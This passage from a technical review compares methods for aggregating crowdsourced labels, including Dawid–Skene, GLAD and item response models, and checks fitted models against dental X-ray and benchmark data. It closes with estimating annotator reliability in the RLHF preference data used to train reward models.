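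A precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 give an F1 of 0.62, which is closer to the lower of the two. Wullschleger and colleagues computed F1 for each class and averaged the scores, weighted by class size. In the table, "plain IRT" covers their 1PL, 2PL and 3PL models, which treat all wrong labels as equally likely, and CM-IRT covers the three versions with a table of each annotator's typical mistakes.

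| Dataset | Votes per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | Plain IRT | CM-IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopanim | 5.0 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.824–0.825 | 0.844–0.846 |
| MusicGenres | 4.2 | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.788 | 0.794–0.796 | 0.786–0.794 |
| SentimentPolarity | 5.6 | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.916–0.918 | 0.915–0.917 |
| RTE | 10.0 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.919–0.931 | 0.931 |
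| CIFAR-10H | 51.4 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10N | 3.0 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.911–0.912 | 0.915 |

Wullschleger and colleagues used their own version of GLAD because the standard software handles only two labels. They fitted it with the same variational method as their other models.

The largest gains are on music, where the annotators differed most. Their average accuracy was 73%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so identifying the accurate ones could help a lot. Majority vote was right on only 70% of the clips, less than the average annotator. This can happen because the average counts every annotator equally, while people who label more clips have more influence on the vote. WAWA, which weights annotators by their agreement with the current consensus, also scored 0.796, so the gain on music didn't require a model of difficulty.

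On film reviews, annotators' accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 points, and GLAD gained about 0.03 over majority vote. WAWA gained only about 0.005, so a full probability model was more useful here. On RTE, majority vote mislabelled 60 of 720 sentence pairs and the best models mislabelled about 50, but no model beat majority vote by a statistically clear margin.

With 51 votes per image on CIFAR-10H, majority vote got less than 1% of labels wrong, so there was little to improve. CIFAR-10N has only three votes per image, but its annotators were similar in ability, with a standard deviation of six points. Three votes among ten classes also leave little room for weighting. If two annotators who are each 82% accurate choose one label and a third chooses another, the third would have to be more than 99.5% accurate to outvote them, assuming all nine wrong labels are equally likely. Without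 a model of typical mistakes, the weights mainly matter when all three annotators disagree.

Dawid–Skene beats GLAD most clearly on Dopanim. Annotators who confuse the same two species often agree on a wrong label, which causes errors in GLAD and the plain IRT models, as shared mistakes did in Lefort and colleagues' simulation. CM-IRT, which adds item difficulty to the error tables, improved on Dawid–Skene by only 0.003 at most.

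Item response models had the best F1 on four of the six datasets, and Wullschleger and colleagues describe the margins over the next-best method as small. CM-IRT was the most consistent across datasets, which could help projects that don't know in advance what kind of mistakes their annotators make.

### Better probabilities with the same labels

F1 considers only the label that a method chooses. The Brier score also considers its probabilities. If $\hat p_{jk}$ is the estimated probability that item $j$ has label $k$, and $z_{jk}$ is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others, then for $n$ items it is

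$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j\sum_k(\hat p_{jk} - z_{jk})^2$$

Lower scores are better. A fully confident label scores 0 if right and 2 if wrong. If three annotators choose three different labels, one of them correct, giving each label a probability of one third scores 0.67. Picking one of the three at random with full confidence averages 1.33. For datasets with two labels, Wullschleger and colleagues count only one of the two terms, so a fully confident mistake scores 1.

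On CIFAR-10N, GLAD's F1 was practically the same as majority vote's, but its Brier score was 0.131, compared with 0.177 for majority vote. Part of that improvement comes from reporting probabilities instead of single labels, since the raw vote shares scored 0.164. The rest comes from weighting the annotators and items.

Raw vote shares can also make the score worse. On RTE, they scored 0.103, compared with 0.083 for majority vote's hard labels. If seven of ten reasonably good annotators choose the same label, the chance that it is right is usually well above 70%, so the vote share is too cautious. GLAD scored 0.055, the best on that dataset.

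### Whether the estimated abilities and difficulties are right

Experts can supply a photograph's true label but not its true difficulty. To check the estimates other than the labels, Wullschleger and colleagues fitted each of their item response models twice, once with the true labels hidden and once with them supplied, and measured the correlation between the two sets of estimates.

Abilities correlated strongly on every dataset except CIFAR-10N. Difficulties correlated less strongly and less consistently, especially under the 2PL and 3PL models on CIFAR-10H. Discrimination was harder to recover, and the guessing floor was hardest. Adding tables of typical mistakes made little difference to these results.

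The exceptions may be partly due to a lack of variation. CIFAR-10N annotators have similar abilities, so small errors can change their order. On CIFAR-10H, most images are so easy that nearly everyone labels them correctly, which leaves few differences in difficulty to detect.

A high correlation means that hiding the labels had little effect on the estimates. The estimates could still be inaccurate, because both fits use the same votes. If three annotators happen to misread an easy image, both fits will probably rate it as hard. These results are more reassuring for identifying weak annotators than for identifying hard items.

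### Training classifiers with the estimates

Many projects collect labels to train a classifier, so a better test may be whether the estimates improve the classifier. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 images, using a neural network of adjustable accuracy to simulate annotators. Classifiers trained on labels from GLAD or Dawid–Skene made fewer errors than those trained on majority votes. Training on the two models' probabilities instead of their single best labels reduced the errors further.

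Wullschleger and colleagues tested two ways of using the estimated traits to train a classifier on real votes. The first is a curriculum that starts with easy items. After each pass through the data, the method estimates the classifier's ability on the same scale as the annotators' and then trains it only on items whose difficulty is at or below that ability. The second is joint training. The classifier predicts the true label, an item response model converts that prediction into each annotator's likely votes, and training reduces the mismatch with the actual votes.

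The table gives the F1 of the resulting classifiers on new items for three of the datasets. The item response models are all versions of CM-IRT.

| Training method | Dopanim | MusicGenres | CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote labels | 0.798 | 0.635 | 0.885 |
| Dawid–Skene probabilities | 0.819 | 0.677 | 0.884 |
| Curriculum, 1PL | 0.816 | 0.691 | 0.901 |
| Curriculum, 3PL | 0.825 | 0.673 | 0.842 |
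| Joint training, 3PL | 0.779 | 0.684 | 0.921 |
| True labels | 0.909 | 0.783 | 0.889 |

On CIFAR-10H, joint training beat training on the true labels. If a fifth of the voters chose "dog" for an image of a cat, the classifier can learn from the votes that the image looks somewhat like a dog, which it can't learn from the true label alone. This benefit doesn't depend on item response models, since training on raw vote shares scored 0.909.

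The 3PL and 2PL curricula both did worse than majority vote on CIFAR-10H, with the 2PL curriculum at 0.838. These two models also had the least reliable difficulty estimates on that dataset. A curriculum built on poor difficulty estimates could easily withhold useful images, although Wullschleger and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Across the six datasets, no method significantly improved on majority vote in both F1 and calibration. AnnotMix, an existing method that trains on blends of different images and their votes, had the best F1 overall but poor calibration. The curricula tended to preserve calibration better. Wullschleger and colleagues did not tune any method's settings, and they say tuning can change such results substantially.

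They also corrupted the votes on 10% of the training items in two datasets to test whether the classifiers memorised mistakes. Only the 1PL curriculum both reduced memorisation of the corrupted labels and improved the Brier score on new items, but the Brier score improvement was not statistically significant.

### Finding a rare class

In July 2026, Singer and colleagues published a comparison of their CC-Rasch model with GLAD and other methods on a much larger collection of datasets. They focused mainly on recall of the rarer class, such as defects in an inspection system. They also reported balanced accuracy, the average recall across all classes. The results for datasets with two labels were as follows.

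| Method | Recall of the rarer class | Balanced accuracy | Recall with fewer than five votes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.732 | 0.809 | 0.686 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.811 | 0.844 | 0.681 |
| GLAD | 0.720 | 0.812 | 0.524 |
| PLAT | 0.859 | 0.821 | 0.873 |
| CC-Rasch | 0.859 | 0.847 | 0.815 |

PLAT, an earlier method designed for classes of unequal size, has the same recall as CC-Rasch but lower balanced accuracy, so it mislabels more of the common class.

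The number of datasets behind these averages is unclear. The total is 33 in the abstract but 27 in the description of the experiments, where 16 have two labels. The detailed results have 33 entries, 22 of them with two labels, and include one set of bird photographs twice. The averages for all two-label datasets match the 22 entries. According to the text, only two of these datasets have fewer than five votes per item, but the averages in the last column match four entries.

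GLAD's low average recall comes mostly from TREC and the bird photographs. On TREC, a set of judgements about whether documents are relevant to a search, GLAD's recall was 0.080 and majority vote's was 0.432. Based on the reported rates for the bird photographs, GLAD correctly identified 19 of the 48 images of the rarer class, majority vote 27, Dawid–Skene 41 and CC-Rasch 42. Without TREC and the two bird entries, GLAD's average recall would be 0.788 and majority vote's 0.765. GLAD had higher recall than majority vote on 11 of the 22 entries and tied on four.

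Each bird photograph had 39 votes, so GLAD had enough data. It probably failed there because it assumes that annotators are equally accurate on both classes. If most annotators miss the rarer bird, GLAD will treat the few who recognise it as wrong on those photographs and lower their estimated ability. Their votes then count for less, and the rarer bird becomes even harder to find. Dawid–Skene can avoid this because it estimates separate error rates for each class. TREC probably has a similar problem, since majority vote missed more than half of the rarer class there too.

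The result for fewer than five votes needs more caution. It comes from four datasets, one of which is TREC. Another, on loneliness among older adults, seems to have only five items in its rarer class, so GLAD's recall of 0.6 and majority vote's 0.8 differ by one item. The two methods tied on the third. The fourth, a large dataset of product listings, is more informative.

In that dataset, annotators decide whether two listings describe the same product. Each pair has three votes, and about one pair in eight is a match. We can work out the precision from the recall and the reported F1 scores.

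| Method | Share of true matches found | Share of reported matches that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 61% | 57% |
| Dawid–Skene | 64% | 82% |
| GLAD | 52% | 83% |
| CC-Rasch | 83% | 39% |

GLAD found fewer matches than majority vote, but far fewer of the matches it reported were false. CC-Rasch found the most matches, but about three in five of those it reported were wrong. That error rate may be acceptable if an expert checks every reported defect and a missed one could derail a train, but it would make CC-Rasch a poor choice for merging product listings automatically. Dawid–Skene did better than majority vote on both measures without modelling difficulty.

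### What difficulty adds to ability

As in the simulations, we can't tell from a win over majority vote whether modelling ability or modelling difficulty helped. The results for MACE, another method in Wullschleger and colleagues' comparison, help to separate the two because MACE doesn't model item difficulty. It only estimates how often each annotator gives the true label instead of a "spam" answer.

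| Dataset | F1, GLAD | F1, MACE | Brier score, GLAD | Brier score, MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopanim | 0.824 | 0.823 | 0.309 | 0.315 |
| MusicGenres | 0.788 | 0.798 | 0.433 | 0.397 |
| SentimentPolarity | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.069 | 0.075 |
| RTE | 0.926 | 0.922 | 0.055 | 0.069 |
| CIFAR-10H | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.0146 | 0.0149 |
| CIFAR-10N | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.131 | 0.135 |

GLAD and MACE have almost the same F1 scores except on music, where GLAD is worse. GLAD has the better Brier score on five of the six datasets, though some differences are tiny. This fits GLAD's formula, in which difficulty mainly changes confidence. The comparison isn't perfect, because MACE also models which labels each spammer prefers.

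Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) had found similar results in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, which tested six models, including one with item difficulty but no annotator ability. On RTE, that model was right on 89% of items, slightly below majority vote's 90%. A version of Dawid–Skene that also estimated the spread of abilities in the crowd reached 93%, as did a model with both ability and difficulty. In data from an online language game, where half the players had labelled 13 items or fewer, the votes were too sparse to fit item difficulty. Dawid–Skene still reached 94%, compared with 88% for majority vote.

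GLAD sometimes does better than Dawid–Skene. In *A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing and LLM* (2024), which used seven datasets, GLAD outperformed both Dawid–Skene and majority vote. In Singer and colleagues' results, GLAD beat majority vote on 14 of the 22 two-label entries but lost to Dawid–Skene on 13, as scored by macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two classes. GLAD's second-largest gain over majority vote was on the smile photographs, so the 2009 test was close to a best case.

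Dawid–Skene is usually the safer first choice for a project that needs only one label per item, particularly if annotators confuse specific classes or are more accurate on one class than another. Estimating its error tables requires enough votes from each annotator, so a model with a single ability per annotator may be better when there are many classes and few votes. Majority vote does about as well when each item has dozens of votes and most annotators are accurate on every class.

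Modelling difficulty is more useful when a project will use the probabilities, for example to send uncertain items to an expert or train a classifier on soft labels. It could also improve the labels themselves if a few experts outperform the other annotators only on hard items, as in Whitehill and colleagues' simulation, but the benchmarks don't test that case separately. A project that suspects it has such experts could buy gold labels for a sample of the items annotators disagree on and compare the methods on those.

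## Checking a fitted model when true labels are missing

Most projects have no full set of gold labels, so they can't score inferred labels the way the benchmarks do. They can instead check how well the fitted model predicts the annotators' votes. If it predicts them poorly, something in the model is wrong.

### Simulating votes from the fitted model

A posterior predictive check compares the real votes with votes simulated from the fitted model. The analyst goes through four steps:

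1. Draw one plausible set of abilities, difficulties and prevalences from the posterior distribution.
2. Use it to simulate a true label for every item, and then a vote wherever a real annotator cast one.
3. Compute a summary of the simulated votes, such as the number of items on which everyone voted positive.
4. Repeat many times, and find the share of simulated datasets in which the summary is at least as large as in the real one.

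A share near 0.5 means the real votes look typical of the model, while a share near 0 or 1 means the model almost never produces votes like them. Han and colleagues summarize the votes by counting the positive ones per annotator and per item, and note that these counts effectively reject models that wrongly leave out difficulty.

Suppose five annotators each find 80% of truly positive items. If all positive items are equally hard, all five vote positive on 33% of them, and three or four vote positive on 61%. If instead half the items are easy, with 95% accuracy, and half are hard, with 65%, average accuracy is still 80%, but each of those two shares of items becomes 44%. A model that ignores difficulty therefore predicts too many split votes.

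This happens in a set of 3,869 dental X-rays that five dentists checked for decay. *randomLCA* (Beath, 2017) fits two models to these data. The first is the two-class Dawid–Skene model. The second gives each X-ray its own random effect, a shift that makes all five dentists more or less likely to vote positive. A positive shift makes a decayed tooth easier to label correctly and a sound one harder, so the second model is close to a Rasch model with separate sensitivity and specificity. The fitted counts add up to the following totals.

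| Dentists voting positive | Real X-rays | Dawid–Skene | With a random effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,880 | 1,836 | 1,882 |
| 1 | 1,065 | 1,156 | 1,055 |
| 2 | 404 | 313 | 423 |
| 3 | 247 | 290 | 235 |
| 4 | 173 | 216 | 171 |
| 5 | 100 | 58 | 102 |

Dawid–Skene predicts 58 X-rays with unanimous positive votes. Simulated counts would vary around that by about eight, so a dataset with 100 such X-rays would be extremely rare. The model also predicts about 85 too many split votes overall, but too few X-rays with exactly two positive votes.

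A check can only find faults that affect the statistic it compares. For example, a check on the number of positive votes per item could miss two annotators who copy each other, because the copying might barely change that number. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) describes a check on pairs of diagnostic tests that compares how often each combination of results occurs with how often the model predicts it. The same check on pairs of annotators could find a pair whose errors are related.

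### Predicting held-back votes

Posterior predictive checks use the same votes to fit the model and to test it, so a very flexible model can pass by fitting noise. Leave-one-out prediction guards against this. It removes one vote, fits the model to the rest, and records the probability that the model gives to the vote it hasn't seen. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

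$$\text{elpd}_{\text{loo}} = \sum_n \ln p(y_n \mid y_{-n})$$

Here $y_n$ is the held-back vote and $y_{-n}$ is all the others. For example, suppose four dentists' votes give a tooth a 90% probability of decay, and the held-back vote belongs to a dentist with 65% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The predicted chance of a positive vote is $0.9 \times 0.65 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.59$. A positive vote then adds −0.53 to the total score and a negative vote adds −0.89, where a higher total is better.

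Refitting a model for each of more than 19,000 dental votes would take far too long, so Han and colleagues approximate the score from a single fit. They reweight the posterior samples as if each observation in turn had been missing.

The score ranks models against each other, so the top-ranked model may still fit badly. Han and colleagues therefore also use posterior predictive checks, which can show that none of the models fits.

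### X-rays and sentence pairs

Han and colleagues applied both methods to the dental X-rays and to about 3,000 sentence pairs. Nearly 200 online workers had judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other. Han and colleagues compared seven models, including Dawid–Skene and the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL models with and without separate sensitivity and specificity.

On the X-rays, the 2PL model with separate sensitivity and specificity predicted held-out data best. The 1PL and 3PL versions did almost as well, and all three closely matched the number of positive votes per X-ray. The models with a single ability per dentist did much worse on both tests, and Dawid–Skene again predicted too many X-rays with a middling number of positive votes.

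The guessing floor in the 3PL model made the checks more variable without improving the predictions. A floor near 0.5 describes this task badly, because a dentist who sees no decay presumably votes "sound" instead of guessing. In Beath's random-effect model, two of the five dentists find only 40% and 42% of decayed teeth, below the 50% expected from coin-tossing.

Of the seven models, the same 2PL model also predicted the sentence-pair data best. Dawid–Skene predicted too many pairs with a middling number of positive votes, and the 3PL model predicted too few. The 1PL and 2PL models came closer to the real distribution. But no model did well on the posterior predictive check of the ratings themselves, so even the 2PL model misses something about how the workers voted. Han and colleagues point out that these workers cast far fewer votes each than the dentists and included more people whose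 votes carried little information.

### The same votes with different error rates

A model can predict votes perfectly and still infer wrong labels. Suppose two classes are equally common and every annotator is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Now suppose that 10% of the items in each class look as if they belong to the other class, and that each annotator independently reports what an item looks like correctly 90% of the time. Their real accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$. Every possible set of votes has the same probability in both cases, so posterior predictive checks and leave-one-out scores can't distinguish them. With enough annotators, the inferred labels would be almost all correct in the first case and wrong on 10% of items in the second.

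Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, raised this objection to the models that medical statisticians use to evaluate tests without a gold standard. By then, researchers had several ways to model related errors. One is the random effect that Beath used. Another, the finite mixture model, assumes that some cases are so clear that every test gets them right, and that errors on the remaining cases are independent. If a share $\eta$ of the decayed teeth are unmistakable and a dentist finds a share $w$ of the rest, the dentist's sensitivity is

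$$\eta + (1 - \eta)w$$

With $\eta = 0.3$ and $w = 0.5$, for example, it is 65%.

Both models predict more unanimous votes than Dawid–Skene does, for different reasons. Albert and Dodd showed that choosing the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with few tests, comparing the models' fit may not show which form is right. Koukounari and colleagues, summarizing this work, report that the models' estimates differed substantially. They add that the two kinds of dependence are typically very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer. This limit matters for most labelling projects, because few buy more than ten votes per item.

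Albert and Dodd analysed the five dentists' X-rays, among other data, according to R Documentation's *dentistry* page. In Beath's results for the same X-rays, the estimates depend on the model. We can calculate the Dawid–Skene error rates from the fitted counts and compare them with those from the random-effect model.

| | Dawid–Skene | With a random effect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of teeth with decay | 20% | 18% |
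| Sensitivity of dentist 2 | 71% | 65% |
| Sensitivity of dentist 4 | 49% | 42% |
| Sensitivity of dentist 5 | 92% | 86% |

Dawid–Skene fits the votes much worse here, which is a reason to prefer the second column. Fit is much less useful for choosing between the random-effect model, which has two true classes, and a model with no true labels, in which teeth differ only in the severity of decay and each dentist has a threshold for reporting it. BIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters and for which lower is better, is 14,938 for the severity model and 14,945 for the two-class model. AIC, a similar measure with a lighter penalty, reverses the order. Under the severity model, a dentist's sensitivity is undefined until someone chooses how severe decay must be to count as a positive case. Beath kept the two classes because the original analysis had assumed them.

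A good fit is even weaker evidence with only three annotators, because the two-class Dawid–Skene model then has as many parameters as there are independent vote-pattern frequencies. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives explicit formulas for the model's estimates in this case and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when errors are related.

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, also found biased estimates when they simulated five tests with related errors and fitted a model that assumed the errors were independent. They recommend allowing for dependence even when it is uncertain, because doing so reduces precision only slightly. The advice is sensible, but an analyst still has to choose the form of that dependence.

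### What a model's own error estimate covers

A fitted model can also estimate how many of its labels are wrong. If a label has a posterior probability of 95%, its chance of being wrong is 5%, and averaging these chances over all the items gives an expected error rate.

Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025), in *CleanPatrick*, reported such estimates for a public collection of 16,577 photographs of skin conditions. They collected 496,377 votes from 933 medical crowd workers on three questions: whether a photograph belonged in the collection, whether two photographs were near duplicates, and whether a photograph's diagnosis was clearly wrong. They combined the votes using a version of GLAD in which $\beta$ could be negative; its sign gave the label and its size showed how easy the item was. They also centred the prior on ability at zero instead of one, because they had little control over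 who took part.

The model estimated that 1.3% of its labels were wrong for each of the first two questions and 8.4% for the diagnoses. Three dermatology experts then judged 400 items for each question. Their majority verdict matched the crowd's on 96% of items for the first two questions but only 67% for the diagnoses.

The crowd and the experts disagreed about roughly 132 of the 400 diagnoses. The experts thought only 33 of the 400 were clearly wrong, so at least 99 of the disagreements were over diagnoses that the crowd rejected and the experts accepted. If the only problem were too few votes, we would not expect the errors to fall so heavily on one side. The crowd probably had a lower bar for calling a diagnosis "clearly wrong".

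The 8.4% figure can't account for a shared tendency like this, because in GLAD, agreement among workers counts as evidence that they are right. The figure measures the uncertainty left by scarce and conflicting votes, assuming that GLAD describes the workers correctly. More votes from the same crowd would tend to lower it, even if the workers' shared standard didn't change.

The experts' 33% disagreement rate isn't a direct estimate of the error rate either. Gröger and colleagues drew equal numbers of items from 20 bands of the model's probabilities, which may have over-represented doubtful cases. The experts also often disagreed with each other about diagnoses. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.42, below the usual threshold of 0.667 for reliable data.

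Gröger and colleagues used the experts' verdicts to raise the probability threshold for calling a diagnosis wrong from the usual 0.5 to 0.77. Even so, they classed 32% of the collection's diagnoses as errors, compared with 8% in the experts' sample.

### What a few gold labels add

Albert and Dodd's later remedy was to get gold labels for a fraction of the items and fit the model to all the items together, much as clamping does in GLAD. According to the National Institutes of Health summary of their follow-up paper, *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008), even a small percentage of gold labels made the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. In simulations of tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, Koukounari and colleagues found that their models fitted poorly where the disease was rare, and similarly concluded that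 some gold-standard results were needed there to reduce bias.

Gold labels reveal errors directly, including errors that annotators make together. In the earlier example with misleading items, checking 100 randomly chosen labels would turn up about ten mistakes if the misleading items existed and almost none if they didn't. The sample has to include items on which the annotators agree, because a mistake that everyone makes produces no disagreement.

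A rare class requires more gold labels. Estimating a sensitivity of 65% to within about nine percentage points takes around 100 truly positive items. If 18% of teeth have decay, finding 100 positives means checking about 560 randomly chosen X-rays.

The gold labels also need to be accurate. Keddie and colleagues simulated a reference test with 99% specificity but only 65% sensitivity, in a population where half the people were infected. If an analyst treats that test as perfect, the infected people it misses count as healthy, and when another test correctly detects them, the result counts as a false positive. If the tests' errors are independent, another test with 90% specificity and 65% sensitivity would appear to have a specificity of about 76%.

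Singer and colleagues asked whether gold labels are needed to find a rare class. They provided gold labels for part of each dataset to two methods, a weighted majority vote and a version of Dawid–Skene. Both methods used the gold-labelled items to estimate how reliable the annotators were, then labelled the remaining items. CC-Rasch, which models difficulty and ability separately for each class, used only the votes on the remaining items. When the classes were balanced, the weighted majority vote found about as many items of the rarer class as CC-Rasch, or more. As the imbalance grew, CC-Rasch found more of these items than either of the other methods.

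Singer and colleagues attribute CC-Rasch's better results to its model of difficulty, but the gold-supervised methods may also have had too few rare items to learn from. If one item in eight is rare, 80 gold labels include only about ten rare items, and each annotator may have voted on just one or two of them. The comparison measured only recall, which favours a method that labels more items as rare. It also didn't test CC-Rasch with gold labels, so it doesn't show how well CC-Rasch would do with some.

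## Estimating annotator reliability in the preference data that trains AI

In a preference comparison, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. RLHF then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses while staying close to its original behaviour. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) warn in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a language model can exploit a flawed reward model instead of improving, so errors in annotators' choices can affect how the finished system behaves.

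The reward model usually learns through the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If responses A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for the annotator, so a careful expert's vote and a random click affect the rewards equally. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that three influential RLHF projects treated all their feedback as coming from one person, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

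Pooling everyone's votes distorts the estimated rewards even when it preserves their order. Suppose half the annotators choose at random and the other half choose A with probability $\sigma(2(r_A - r_B))$. For a true gap of 1, 69% of all votes go to A, and the pooled model estimates a gap of 0.80. If the true gap triples to 3, 75% go to A and the estimate rises by only about a third, to 1.09.

### A reward gap is an inverse difficulty

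The simplest remedy gives annotator $i$ a multiplier $\gamma_i$:

$$P(i \text{ prefers A}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_i(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

If A has the higher reward, this is the probability that the annotator chooses the better response. If B has the higher reward, the annotator chooses it with probability $1 - \sigma(\gamma_i(r_A - r_B))$, which equals $\sigma(\gamma_i(r_B - r_A))$. In both cases,

$$P(i \text{ chooses the higher-reward response}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_i\,|r_A - r_B|\big)$$

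This is GLAD's formula, with ability $\alpha_i = \gamma_i$ and $\beta_j = |r_A - r_B|$. The true label is the response with the higher reward, and the difficulty is one divided by the reward gap. When two responses have equal rewards, the difficulty is infinite and even the best annotator chooses each with probability 1/2.

GLAD gives each annotator a single ability, which is less of a drawback for preference data than for rare defects. Han and colleagues recommend using one accuracy for both labels when the categories have no natural order, as in a choice between two consumer brands. "Response A" and "response B" are also arbitrary names. But an annotator who favours whichever response appears first would have a different accuracy for each position, which a single ability can't represent.

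GLAD gives every item its own $\beta_j$, unrelated to the others. In the preference model, the gap that takes the place of $\beta_j$ is the difference between two responses' rewards, so the gaps have to add up. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 0.5, then A beats C by 1.5, and an annotator with $\gamma = 1$ should get the three comparisons right 73%, 62% and 82% of the time. A neural reward model computes each reward from the text, which links the gaps further and lets it predict the difficulty of a comparison that nobody has voted on.

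The accuracy of these predictions depends on the accuracy of the reward model. If it overrates long answers, annotators who prefer short, correct ones will seem to get easy comparisons wrong, and their estimated reliability will fall. GLAD doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use the text, but it has to estimate each comparison's difficulty from the votes on that comparison alone.

The multiplier also changes how much each vote counts during training. A vote pushes the gap towards the annotator's choice with strength $\gamma_i(1 - \sigma(\gamma_i d))$, where $d$ is the current gap in favour of that choice. When the two rewards are equal, a vote from an annotator with $\gamma = 2$ has ten times the effect of one from an annotator with $\gamma = 0.2$, whereas under the standard model both have the same effect.

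### From Crowd-BT to rationality parameters

Annotator reliability entered the Bradley–Terry model well before RLHF became common. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, in which annotator $i$ agrees with the true preference with probability $\eta_i$:

$$P(i \text{ prefers A}) = \eta_i\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1 - \eta_i)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

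An $\eta_i$ of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, 0.5 describes an annotator who votes at random, and 0 describes one who reverses every answer. Crowd-BT differs most from the multiplier model on easy comparisons.

| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better response, Crowd-BT with $\eta$ = 0.8 | Multiplier model with $\gamma$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
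| 10 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

With an ability multiplier, even a weak annotator hardly ever gets an obvious comparison wrong, whereas in Crowd-BT the same annotator still errs a fifth of the time. The multiplier is therefore better for describing poor judgement and Crowd-BT for describing inattention.

Chen and colleagues compared the two on real votes from a crowdsourcing platform, where 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read. They cast 12,728 votes on pairs drawn from 491 documents with known reading levels. With the same moderate regularization, plain Bradley–Terry ordered 68.2% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.6% for a version equivalent to the multiplier and 69.8% for Crowd-BT. Taking a majority vote on each pair first lowered the score to 66.9%. The gains are small, perhaps because the annotators were fairly good to begin with.

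Later work has mostly used the multiplier. Researchers in reward learning call it the rationality parameter and usually write it as $\beta$, but this section uses $\gamma$ to avoid confusion with GLAD's $\beta$. Liu and colleagues trace its use through a 2020 paper on reward-rational choice by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, a 2023 paper on learning from demonstrations by Hao and colleagues, and two papers about choosing which annotator to ask.

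The earlier of those two, *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023), assumed that each annotator's rationality was known in advance and found that a less rational annotator can often be more informative. If A is even slightly better than B, a perfect annotator always picks A, which reveals the order but not the size of the gap. If annotators with rationality $\gamma = 1$ pick A 60% of the time, the gap must be about 0.4, and if they pick it 95% of the time, the gap is about 2.9. The rate of mistakes therefore shows how difficult the comparison is, but only if $\gamma$ is already known.

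Freedman and colleagues showed how to estimate an annotator's rationality, $\gamma_i$. The log odds that annotator $i$ picks A over B are $\gamma_i(r_A - r_B)$, so when two annotators judge the same pair, dividing one's log odds by the other's cancels the unknown gap $r_A - r_B$. If one picks A 90% of the time and the other 70%, their log odds are 2.20 and 0.85, and the first is about 2.6 times as rational. The absolute values remain unknown unless the gap is known. In simulations with two annotators whose rationality was 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is good enough to tell a random annotator from a reliable one but not to make fine distinctions. The method also needs the probability that each annotator picks A, which is hard to estimate because people who label text seldom judge the same pair repeatedly.

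In recent work on ranking, *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) combines the Bradley–Terry model with a Bayesian treatment of rater quality, and *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares several models that estimate each annotator's precision together with the item scores. Liu and colleagues object that a single number per person is too rigid, since someone may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others. Newer models let rationality vary with the type of prompt or the annotator's background.

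### Reliability-weighted training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether estimating reliability produces a better language model. Its method, RGPO, starts with a Dawid–Skene model that has three possible true labels: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. RGPO then discards the comparisons it labels as ties and trains on the rest, giving more weight to those on which reliable annotators agree.

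An annotator's reliability score is the average of the three diagonal entries in their error table. Someone whose votes don't depend on the true label scores exactly one third. Avoiding ties lowers the score. An annotator who is right on 90% of the comparisons where one response is better, but never votes for a tie, scores $(0.9 + 0.9 + 0)/3 = 0.6$.

The weighting is gentler than it sounds. RGPO computes a consistency $s$, which is 1 when everyone who expressed a preference agrees and 0 when the reliability-weighted votes split evenly. The training weight is

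$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \tanh(s/\lambda)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. This is never below 0.5 or above 1, so an evenly split comparison keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one. With $\lambda = 1$ and equally reliable annotators, a 3–2 vote gets a weight of 0.51 and a 5–0 vote gets 0.88.

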